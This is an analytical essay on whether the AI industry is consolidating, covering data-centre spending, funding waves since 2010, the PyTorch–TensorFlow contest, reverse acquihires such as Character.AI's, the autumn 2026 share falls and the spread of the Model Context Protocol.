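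A bust would also leave more than chips. Kshirsagar cites a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that computing hardware will take about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure, power and cooling 25%, and construction 15%. The assessment of Jean Zay assumes that cooling equipment lasts 20 years and the power supply 25. So perhaps 40% of the money is going into assets that last for decades, and these, rather than the chips, are the counterpart of fibre. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy such assets cheaply. They would probably rent out space to newcomers, who would still have to find chips.

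### The clouds behind OpenAI and Anthropic

Kshirsagar's forecast also assumes that each leading model company is tied to a cloud company, OpenAI to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon. These ties were already loosening when he described them. The article that calls Microsoft's infrastructure exclusive also lists $22.4 billion of OpenAI contracts with CoreWeave and about $2 billion that Google had invested in Anthropic. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

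A company with several suppliers can bargain with them and move its work if one fails, but it still depends on a small group. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have better access to data, customers and talent than cloud rivals such as Oracle and CoreWeave. It is therefore fair to describe OpenAI and Anthropic as tied to the largest clouds, though not to a single one.

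### Open-weight models as the new fibre

Kshirsagar names open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as the main counterweight to all this. They could also be the asset that a bust leaves behind. If a developer goes bankrupt, its creditors can seize its chips but can't recall the copies of its model that others have downloaded. Any company that can rent a few servers can still offer the model to customers, which limits what the largest providers can charge.

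A model becomes outdated even though it doesn't wear out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* treats each released version as an asset whose rental value falls over time, like a chip's. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry the traffic of 2010 with new equipment at each end, whereas a language model left over from a bust would fall further behind every year unless someone paid to train a successor. Kshirsagar suggests public access to computing power as one answer. Lucie 7B, an open model that a French consortium trained on Jean Zay, is a small example, with a tenth as many parameters as the model that ran on the $60 cards.

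### Who buys in a bust

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Acting early matters because American merger rules let a company defend a takeover by showing that its target would otherwise fail, and in a bust that defence would be available for many targets at once.

Wheeler wants policymakers to regulate how AI's owners behave rather than specify the technical details. *Governing the AI transition* (Brookings, 2026), which looks back at the American telecoms law of 1996, argues that AI is moving too fast for rules that detailed. In 1996, legislators worried that established phone companies would use their control of essential facilities to shut competitors out. *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) raises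 the same concern about AI applications, whose future builders need infrastructure that a few companies control. Wheeler complained in a January speech to the European Parliament, published by Brookings (2026), that the AI market was forming with "remarkably few constraints".

Kshirsagar makes more specific proposals. He wants government-supported AI infrastructure projects to disclose realistic chip lifetimes, and he wants standard interfaces for models and clouds so that customers can switch suppliers. Standard interfaces would help make Cusick's claim about standards come true through policy. They might also weaken the leading AI companies more than a common track gauge weakened the leading railways, since an AI customer can usually reach more than one supplier.

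Past busts support Wheeler on consolidation but are less clear about which companies absorb the others. Insull's empire and WorldCom were among the largest companies in their industries, and the busts destroyed them. Income from elsewhere protects a company. Smith gives the example of one that earns $50 billion a year and spends $40 billion on data centres, which could lose the whole investment and carry on. In December 2025 he thought that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had until recently been in that position, but that rising spending might soon force some of them to borrow. CoreWeave and the independent model companies had no such income to fall back on, so they are the most likely to be for sale. If the largest companies have borrowed too heavily by then, the buyers may have to come from outside the industry.

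## Waves within AI since 2010

Several fields within AI have had a boom and a slump since 2010, including computer vision (software that interprets images), self-driving cars and office automation. These fields are closer precedents for today's market than railways or middleware because they used much of the same technology and trained some of the same people. Among the founders of China's large-model companies, 22% came from companies in an earlier AI wave, most often computer vision.

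That figure comes from a dataset that the Chinese media outlet Dongcha Beating built to compare AI's past booms. Huxiu published the results as *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and gained a new understanding of bubbles", 2026). The dataset covers 914 companies, 1,742 funding and valuation events, and 15 waves since 1956.

This is an outlet's own dataset, not an academic study, and many of its comparisons rest on a few dozen companies. The compilers searched industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, records of failed start-ups and research reports for companies of some importance, so obscure companies that failed quietly are probably missing. Goldfarb and colleagues avoided this problem in their dot-com study by starting from requests for funding.

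### Money moved between fields

Dongcha Beating found that investors often abandoned a single field but rarely AI as a whole. Companies in enterprise AI and robotic process automation, which is software that does repetitive office work, raised $5.1 billion in 2021. Over the next two years they averaged less than $0.7 billion a year, a fall of 86%. Funding for computer vision fell by 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak, and funding for medical AI by 75% after 2021. (These field totals are in 2025 dollars.)

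Private investment in AI as a whole fell much less. According to Stanford's AI Index, it fell from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $344.7 billion in 2025. Dongcha Beating names only the late 1980s as a time when money and people left AI together. Investors have also returned to fields they had left. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

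This record offers limited reassurance for 2026. AI could survive a slump in computer vision because vision was only one part of it, but developers of the most advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. An 86% fall from that level would remove about $253 billion. That is almost six times what self-driving, AI chips and AI drug discovery raised together in the same months, so these fields could hardly absorb the money.

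### Self-driving and computer vision

After a field cooled, its funding was usually concentrated in fewer companies, which Dongcha Beating calls the most stable pattern in its data. From 2016 to 2021, 35 self-driving companies raised money, and the leader, General Motors' Cruise, took 23% of it. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies raised money, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, took 68%.

Dongcha Beating describes the first wave as an expensive selection process in which road tests and accident records eliminated most companies, so investors in the second wave knew which ones to back. The size of recent deals may also be part of the explanation. Rounds of $1 billion or more made up 4.4% of all AI funding rounds in 2021 and 17.8% in 2026, and a few such rounds can account for most of a field's total.

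The number of self-driving companies raising money fell only from 35 to 30. Even that drop is weak evidence of fewer suppliers, because the second period is half as long as the first, so companies had less time to raise money.

Computer vision was the exception. Its HHI fell from 0.30 to 0.10 (3,000 to 1,000 on the percentage-based scale). Dongcha Beating attributes this to SenseTime, the leading company, losing 83% of its market value from its peak while the whole field shrank.

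### Why these are not shares of sales

A company's share of funding measures what investors put into it over a few years. A company with no customers can raise more than anyone else, while a profitable one may not need to raise anything. Tesla, for example, can pay for self-driving work from its car sales, and that spending doesn't appear in a count of funding rounds. Market value depends on the profits investors expect, so it can change a great deal in a week without any change in sales.

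If the leading firm in a field is worth $50 billion and ten rivals are worth $5 billion each, the HHI calculated from market values is 0.275. If the leader's shares then lose 83% and the rivals' shares don't move, the index drops to about 0.09, even though every customer in this example could still be buying from the same supplier as before. The drop in computer vision was close to this.

Waymo's 68% share of funding therefore shows that investors expected it to win in self-driving, but not that it is the dominant supplier. Similarly, the low index for computer vision doesn't rule out a dominant supplier in that field. Investors have been wrong before. Cruise raised the most money in the first wave, but it lost more than $10 billion and did not survive as an independent company.

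### How companies left

The data on exits is more relevant to the claim about fewer vendors. Other companies absorbed 60% of the 25 AI companies in the dataset that exited up to 2009, 83% of the 35 that exited in the 2010s, 77% of the 31 from 2020 to 2022, and 70% of the 97 since 2023. Dongcha Beating expected the share to rise as the largest technology companies grew, but found no clear trend. The groups are too small to reveal a modest trend, since one company in the earliest group changes its share by four percentage points.

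In total, buyers absorbed about 136 of 188 companies, or 72%, which fits Cusick's observation that most of the Object Web's vendors ended up inside larger companies. But the percentages cover only companies that exited, and about four-fifths of the 914 had not, so the number of suppliers could grow even if buyers absorb most of those that exit.

The acquisition rate also varied by field. Among companies that have exited, buyers took 19 of the 21 generative-AI application companies and all six developers of advanced models, in some cases by hiring the leaders and licensing the technology. The rate was 56% in computer vision and 64% in self-driving, where most of the other exiting companies closed or went bankrupt. Those two fields have been through a slump, while the newer ones have had exits only during a boom, when buyers have plenty of money. More of the application companies may close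 if funding becomes scarce.

### Promises that came late

The dataset also includes 239 public promises and predictions that named a year, the earliest from 1958. Dongcha Beating gives results for 124 of them, and most of the others are presumably not yet due. Companies, researchers and governments met 13 of the 124 on time (about 10%), five late and 17 in part. The other 89 remain unmet.

Of the 239 promises, 95 were about self-driving, and only six of those came true. In 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities in 2019, but it didn't start charging for rides until June 2022, in San Francisco. Elon Musk made 78 of the promises, so the overall result depends heavily on one industry and one person.

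An optimistic date also helps a company raise money, so the record is a good reason to distrust companies' timetables but a poor way to judge forecasters who have nothing to sell, such as Cusick.

The delays affected how self-driving consolidated. Some of the best-funded firms left before there was much output, so this was not a shakeout in the strict sense. Ford and Volkswagen, for example, closed their joint company, Argo AI, in 2022, when the public could hardly buy a driverless ride anywhere.

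### The contest between deep-learning frameworks

Deep-learning frameworks, the programs researchers and engineers use to build and train neural networks, are a closer comparison for Cusick's forecast than self-driving companies, because the forecast is about tools and self-driving companies sell rides.

Suppose a programmer wants to predict a flat's rent by multiplying its floor area by some number, *w*. The framework makes a prediction for a flat whose rent is known and measures the error. It then works out how a small change in *w* would affect the error, and adjusts *w* to reduce the error. A large language model is trained in much the same way, but with billions of such numbers. The framework also passes the calculations to the chip in a form it can run, so the programmer needn't write separate code for each type of chip.

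Around 2015, programmers could choose from many frameworks, including Torch, MXNet, Microsoft's CNTK, and two from universities, Theano and Caffe. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and hoped outsiders would adopt it as a common way of expressing machine-learning algorithms, according to a statement by its engineer Jeff Dean in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). Facebook, now Meta, followed with PyTorch, which dates to January 2017 according to its developers' paper, *PyTorch* (2019).

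TensorFlow originally made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each line immediately, so a programmer could stop halfway and see what had gone wrong. TensorFlow was better suited to finished products because its models could run on phones and on servers without Python.

Horace He, a Cornell student who had interned on the PyTorch team, compared the two frameworks in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* for The Gradient. The table combines his figures, which include paper counts from five leading conferences, with a later figure from *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025). The two surveys are O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* and *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (Berry, Berry and Griffin, 2026).

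| Period | Measure | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Papers at five conferences (The Gradient) | 38% | 62% |
| 2019 | Papers at the same conferences (The Gradient) | 67% | 33% |
| 2018–2019 | New job listings (The Gradient) | 1,437 | 1,541 |
| 2018–2019 | New stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub (The Gradient) | 7,200 | 13,700 |
| About 2019 | Use among more than 1,300 survey respondents (O'Reilly) | About a third | About half |
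| By 2025 | Machine-learning papers with published code (Yue and Nagle) | Almost 70% | – |
| March 2026 | Votes for "market leader" (Berry and colleagues) | 31.9% | 37.8% |

PyTorch overtook TensorFlow among researchers within about two and a half years of its release, although TensorFlow had an early lead and Google's backing. Companies were slower to switch. The 2026 survey is poor evidence that TensorFlow still leads, since respondents named the brand they saw as the leader, not the one they used. PyTorch won the survey's vote for innovation by 45.0% to 29.8%.

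The Gradient describes what amounts to a network effect. Once most researchers used PyTorch, a newcomer could find more published code for it and was more likely to have collaborators who knew it. Switching was also easier for researchers than for companies, because many researchers write new code for each project, while companies have to keep their old systems running.

TensorFlow and PyTorch grew more alike in design as they competed. TensorFlow began running code line by line by default, and PyTorch added a way to export models that could run without Python. But a program written for one still didn't work in the other.

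### ONNX and the PyTorch Foundation

Facebook and Microsoft tried to reduce this incompatibility in 2017 with the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), a common file format for trained models. A developer can train a model in one framework, export it to ONNX as a list of standard operations and learned numbers, and run it with other software. This is close to the converter route that Farrell and Simcoe describe, because the frameworks stay different. ONNX makes it easier to move a finished model, but a programmer who changes frameworks still has to rewrite the training code.

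PyTorch came closer to being a common standard simply because so many people used it. In September 2022 Meta handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation (2022), a non-profit that looks after shared software. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation* (2022) lists initial board members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Gradient had foreseen some of this alliance three years earlier, when it argued that Google's wish to control everything from chips to software gave Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia a reason to support PyTorch.

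Meta's motives for sharing PyTorch were partly commercial. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation and found that companies hoped, among other things, to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had been very valuable because it made outside research easier for the company to use.

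Yue and Nagle measured the effect of the change of control by recording who contributed code to PyTorch from April 2020 to September 2023, comparing chip makers with application developers and cloud companies. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% after the handover, while Meta's fell sharply. The increase came from chip makers. A chip maker has to write code inside PyTorch for its own chips, and would lose that investment if Meta stopped supporting those chips. An application developer depends only on PyTorch's public interface, which Meta was unlikely to change much, so the handover made less difference to application developers.

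ChatGPT appeared two months after the handover, and the excitement that followed could also have made chip makers more eager to contribute. Yue and Nagle also used TensorFlow contributors as a comparison group, which should remove the effect of a general rise in interest but not of one specific to PyTorch. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the foundation had no part in the study.

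A neutral board has not made PyTorch independent of large companies. Automated testing alone costs more than $1.5 million a month, and Meta and Amazon pay the most, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026). The foundation nevertheless now hosts other AI tools as well. It added three projects in 2025, including vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently, and in April 2026 it added Safetensors, a file format for storing trained models.

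### A standard that nobody sells

PyTorch became both a de facto standard and, among researchers, the single dominant product. It best meets the test for a common standard at the interface between software and chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all contribute code to it, and so does Google, which controls TensorFlow but wants PyTorch to run on its own chips. The number of serious competitors also fell. Apart from TensorFlow, Yue and Nagle name only Google's newer JAX as a possible equal.

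But PyTorch is free, so this was not a winner-take-all market in sales or profit. Meta wrote about 71% of the changes to PyTorch's code up to 2024 but has no revenue from the framework. Apache's long lead among web servers similarly brought its makers little or no revenue.

All three testable parts of Cusick's forecast therefore came true for frameworks: fewer competitors, a common standard and no seller with most of the revenue. The process took about seven years, from TensorFlow's release to the creation of the PyTorch Foundation, which is within the forecast's ten-year deadline. Frameworks are AI tools, and they fit the forecast better than any other case so far.

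However, this is not an encouraging precedent for independent toolmakers. Google and Meta could give frameworks away because they earned their money elsewhere, while a start-up would have had to charge for what they offered free. The profits went instead to neighbouring layers of the industry, such as chips. PyTorch now runs on several companies' chips, but one company still dominates the market for AI processors, according to Akimitsu's figures.

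## Mergers, failures and falling share prices in AI, 2024 to 2026

Evidence of consolidation in AI has to come from the companies that have merged, closed or lost their staff since 2024, and from the new ones that have replaced them. In November 2026 Anthropic completed the largest stock-market flotation in history, and AI shares fell sharply a day later, but neither event changed the number of companies selling AI.

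### How much money is involved

AI spending is now large relative to the American economy. According to Huxiu, capital spending by four giant technology companies has risen to 2.44% of American GDP, or roughly $750 billion a year. Investment in information equipment and software has reached 5.37% of GDP, more than at the peak of the dot-com boom. Over the past few years, large companies' own funds and debt have become more important sources of funding than venture capital, and AI-related bond issues come to an estimated $680 billion or more.

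Venture capitalists put 82.7% of their American investment into AI in 2026, up from 35.3% in 2021. The typical AI company now raises money again after seven months, down from 15 in 2021. Start-ups that grow by raising money this often depend on investors staying enthusiastic, because few could last long on their own income.

Revenue is growing too, but from a much lower level. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That was nearly 20% below the company's internal target, so the target must have been a little over $60 billion.

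### The falls of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, while the Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 11.6%. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November alone. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, puts the loss in Nvidia's market value at more than $2.5 trillion.

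Anthropic's flotation the day before had not stopped the selling. The company sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. The price peaked at $115.10 soon after trading began, but closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below the peak. Anthropic keeps the money whatever happens to the share price, so it is much less likely to need another company to buy it.

AI shares then recovered some of their losses. On 1 December the S&P 500 rose for the third day in a row, according to CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026). But on 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.36% and Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The selling was narrow. With an hour of trading left, more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, according to Associated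 Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

### Why the shares fell

Investors had several separate worries, and these have different implications for the number of AI suppliers.

Credit was becoming more expensive. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main interest rate again in December, and the American government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. Rising rates had also hurt the dot-coms in 2000. They favour consolidation because they do the most damage to companies that borrow to build data centres, such as CoreWeave, and the least to companies that can pay out of profits.

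Investors also doubted that AI would ever earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres. The Associated Press describes these concerns as much deeper than Nvidia's troubles. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in Tokyo on 4 December but closed down 7%, partly because of the report that OpenAI had missed its targets. If the doubts last, start-ups that need new money every few months will run short first.

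Voters in the American midterm elections overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres, according to Bomey. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the Democrats' victories raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in construction. A pause would reduce Nvidia's sales, but it would protect today's largest cloud companies by making existing data centres more valuable and preventing newcomers from building their own.

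Nvidia also had problems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left and later returned amid a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, was investigating the company's accounting. On 4 December Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing. None of this implies that customers want less AI. In November Nvidia had reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027.

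### The comparison with 2000

The Wall Street Journal compared these falls with those of 2000. Kommersant's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* ("The WSJ sees a similarity between the AI share sell-off and the dot-com crash", 2026) gives the Journal's figures, which measure each fall from the year's high.

| | Fall in 2026 | Fall in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 64% | 60% |
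| Oracle | 60% | 37% |
| Nvidia | 48% | 62% |
| S&P 500 | 12% | Almost 15% |

Intel and Oracle fell further in 2026 than Nvidia did, so Nvidia's scandal can't be the main reason AI shares fell. An important difference from 2000, according to the Journal, is that the earlier crash hit a wide range of companies, while this one has mostly hit AI. The Journal blames the 2026 falls partly on a speculative bubble in data centres and their equipment. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, almost quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after it went public in 2025, then fell back to their original price.

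The comparison covers only the beginning of the dot-com crash. A second wave of selling followed in 2001, during a recession. The Journal says the American economy has been resilient so far, but warns that further falls in share prices could reduce investment in AI infrastructure and hurt equipment makers, energy suppliers and their lenders.

Share prices are also a poor guide to how many suppliers will close, as Goldfarb and colleagues found for the dot-coms. New funding matters more to a young company, and it almost disappeared after the dot-com crash. AI funding had not collapsed in this way by early December 2026. Anthropic had just raised more in a flotation than any company before it, and OpenAI was preparing for a possible flotation in 2027.

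### How a reverse acquihire works

Most of the large AI deals since 2024 are not ordinary takeovers. In an "acquihire", a company buys a start-up mainly to get its staff. A reverse acquihire gets the staff without buying the start-up, usually as follows:

1. The large company pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the start-up can still sell the technology to others.
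2. The large company hires the founders and the core technical team.
3. The start-up uses the licence fee mainly to repay its investors.
4. The start-up carries on with its name, its product and its remaining staff.

The buyer acquires neither the company nor control of it, so the deal does not go through the usual merger review. Early investors do well, but Huxiu points out that the employees who stay and later investors carry more of the risk.

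This is a new way of dividing up a company. When Symbolics, the Lisp machine maker, went bankrupt in the 1990s, its remaining valuable assets were its patents, equipment and customer list. These sold for about $535,000, and the shareholders got nothing. In AI, the most valuable asset is often a small group of researchers, who can leave before the company fails.

### Character.AI, from $2.7 billion to bankruptcy

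Character.AI runs an app for creating and talking to chatbot characters. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired one of Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer.

Character.AI lasted another two years. In September 2026 the Walt Disney Company hired its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who took many of the technical staff with him, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney's hiring and licence offer together amounted to a reverse acquihire like Google's, for less than 1% of the price Google paid.

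People disagree about why the company failed. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Families had sued it over suicides and self-harm among teenagers who used the app. Siegler emphasises the deals that took its leaders, and calls such "hackquisitions" a disaster. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, cites court filings in which the company says that its legal costs contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

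The filings are the best evidence, because a company with expensive lawsuits has a strong incentive to blame them. But the filings don't establish Koebler's broader claim about the economics of AI, because Character.AI had high running costs and little revenue, while some other AI companies with high costs have fast-growing revenue. The filings also don't rule out Google's deal as a cause, since Character.AI might have found a better business if it had kept its founders.

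The Character.ai app may well survive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for it in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was in cash, that the sale covers 21 million user accounts, and that state regulators were opposing it ahead of a court hearing due on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves the sale, the number of chatbot apps will not change.

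### The main deals since 2024

The table uses figures from Huxiu and, for Windsurf and Cursor, from Parekh (2026), *‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*, a technology analyst's newsletter. The prices come from press reports, and not all of the companies have confirmed them.

| Company | Year | Buyer | Reported price | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (models) | 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | Licence; hired co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff |
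| Character.AI (chatbots) | 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | Licence; hired Noam Shazeer |
| Scale AI (training data) | 2025 | Meta | $14.3 billion | Bought 49% of the shares; hired chief executive Alexandr Wang |
| Windsurf (coding tool) | 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | Licence; hired the chief executive and some researchers |
| Enfabrica (networking chips) | 2025 | Nvidia | $900 million | Reverse acquihire |
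| Groq (AI chips) | 2025 | Nvidia | $20 billion | Licence; hired the founders and most of the staff |
| Poolside (coding models) | 2026 | Nvidia | $6 billion | Licence; hired 109 staff |
| Cursor (coding tool) | 2026 | SpaceX | More than $60 billion | Outright purchase |

SpaceX had also absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. That merger barely changes the number of independent suppliers, because Elon Musk already ran both companies and SpaceX had not been selling models. The purchase of Cursor matters more because it put a leading independent coding tool under the same owner as a model developer.

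Poolside shows how hard it can be to classify these deals. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that a letter about the agreement insisted it was not an acquisition. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, which would give it about 8% of the shares, and Poolside's existing shareholders would get a payout from Nvidia's money, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工* ("Nvidia to pay $6 billion to license Poolside's AI models, invest $1 billion more and take on over 100 staff"). The valuation suggests that Nvidia expects Poolside to remain a working business, but a company that has lost more than 100 staff to one of its shareholders is not fully independent.

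Counting company names would miss most of this, just as it would have missed the decline of the expert-system shell vendors. Only Cursor and Windsurf have clearly lost their independence through a change of ownership, with another start-up buying what remained of Windsurf. If the test is whether the original team still works there, almost all of the companies have stopped being independent. It is probably fairest to count a company for as long as it develops and sells a competing product, which requires checking each one separately.

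### What competition authorities can do

American lawmakers have criticised Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside as ways around merger review. These deals do avoid the automatic review that requires companies to notify the authorities before completing a purchase, but an authority can sometimes examine a reverse acquihire anyway. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

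Many of the other deals might also have passed a review. Buying Character.AI outright would hardly have changed Google's share of the model market, and Nvidia was not one of the main sellers of coding models when it made its agreement with Poolside.

Groq is different because it designed AI chips and Nvidia has about 86% of the AI processor market, by Akimitsu's figures. When two companies merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by twice the product of their market shares. Even if Groq had only 1% of the market, a full merger would have added 2 × 86 × 1 = 172 points. Under American guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points in a market already above 1,800. A takeover of Groq would probably have faced a serious challenge. The licence gave Nvidia most of the benefits of a takeover without that challenge.

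A long fall in share prices would make the authorities' task harder, because more buyers could use the failing-company defence that worries Wheeler.

### New companies are still growing

The best counterexample to steady consolidation began with the Windsurf deal in the table. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, but its agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft the intellectual property, and the purchase fell through. Google then licensed the technology and hired the founders. Cognition, the start-up behind the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company.

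Cognition, then less than three years old, was worth $48 billion by September 2026, nearly twice as much as in May. Its annualised revenue rose from $492 million to about $900 million in the same four months. Its customers include Nvidia, Citi and Mercedes. Parekh considers it the first company to have made something very valuable from what was left after a reverse acquihire.

The valuation, about 53 times revenue, came before share prices fell in the autumn. Cognition could use up as much as $800 million of cash in 2026, so it still depends on investors. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, looks less exposed. It expects about $600 million in annual recurring revenue, more than half of it from large businesses, and is considering going public in 2028.

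People who leave large AI companies also start new competitors. In Huxiu's data, 38% of the founders of America's leading model developers came from another such developer, and 27% from a large technology company. OpenAI has produced 26 founders of AI companies. All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by March 2026. A reverse acquihire can therefore remove one competitor but lead to several new ones a few years later, when the people hired leave to start their own companies.

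### Is the number of independent firms falling?

Consolidation in AI varies by layer. In chips, Nvidia has hired the teams of Groq and Enfabrica, but investors are funding other companies to replace them. AI chip companies raised $15.4 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $0.9 billion in 2023. The number of companies trying to compete with Nvidia is probably not falling, although one of the more advanced challengers has lost most of its staff.

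Cloud companies are under more financial pressure than they were a year ago, but the main specialists, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, were all still trading as separate companies on 4 December. Their shares fell sharply that day, and CoreWeave was down 12% in the afternoon. If credit stays expensive, takeovers seem most likely among these specialists, because they need to keep buying chips and the largest cloud companies could afford to take them over.

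The OECD's count of model developers was still rising in spring 2026. Takeovers and licensing deals have removed several leading developers, but newcomers have more than replaced them. The number may have fallen since April, but reversing the earlier rise would take many more deals like the Poolside agreement in August.

Coding tools, which are closest to what Cusick had in mind, are the clearest case of consolidation. Of Windsurf, Cursor and Cognition, only Cognition is still independent, and it owns what remains of Windsurf. Demand for these tools is growing quickly, so this looks like the start of a shakeout in the strict sense. But the evidence covers only three companies in one part of the tools layer, and Cognition's rise shows that a newcomer can still grow quickly.

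Huxiu's data shows that most AI application companies that leave the market are acquired, but it doesn't show whether new ones are entering faster. Character.AI's bankruptcy is the most prominent failure so far, but a buyer intends to keep the product running.

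## Common standards for AI tools and agents

An AI agent is of little use to a business until it can reach the company's files, databases and other programs. Without a common standard, someone has to write a separate link between each AI application and each of these tools. Ten applications and 50 tools could need 10 × 50 = 500 links. If everyone uses the same protocol, developers have to add it only once to each application and each tool, or 10 + 50 = 60 times in total. An eleventh application then means adding the protocol once more instead of writing 50 new links.

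A shared protocol saves work only if several applications use it. Connecting one application to 50 tools means writing 50 links without a protocol, but 51 pieces of work with one, because the application and each tool must support it. So the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, would have saved toolmakers almost no work if only Anthropic's own Claude applications had used it.

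### One tool call through MCP

Suppose an employee of the online shop in the CORBA example asks an AI application how many kettles are in the warehouse. The shop runs an MCP server, a small program that gives AI applications access to the stock records. Under the current version of the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own announcement, describes, the exchange works as follows:

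1. The application connects to the server's web address. It needs no introduction, because every request carries the protocol version and the application's name. It can ask what the server supports by calling `server/discover`, but this is optional.
2. The application sends the request `tools/list`. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. One of the tools is `stock_level`, which takes a product's name. The reply also states how long the application may reuse the list before asking again.
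3. The application passes the descriptions to the language model along with the employee's question. The model chooses `stock_level` and fills in "kettle" as the product.
4. The application sends a `tools/call` request containing `{"name": "stock_level", "arguments": {"product": "kettle"}}`.
5. The server looks up the number with ordinary code and returns it. The application gives the result to the model, which writes the answer.

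A tool that needs confirmation, for example before it deletes files, can return a question instead of a result. The application then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached.

Until July 2026, an MCP exchange began with a greeting, after which the server issued a session number that every later request had to carry. A busy service runs many copies of its server, and each application's requests had to go back to the copy that issued its number. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) describes how much harder this made MCP servers to run than ordinary web servers. Since the change in July, any copy has been able to answer any request.

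### From Anthropic's protocol to a shared one

On 26 March 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI, Anthropic's most direct competitor, would support MCP across its products. By September OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT and several of its developer tools. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* compares this with Apple's decision to sell the 1998 iMac with only USB ports, which forced the makers of other equipment to adopt USB.

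In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic still has influence over the protocol because one of its engineers, David Soria Parra, is a lead maintainer.

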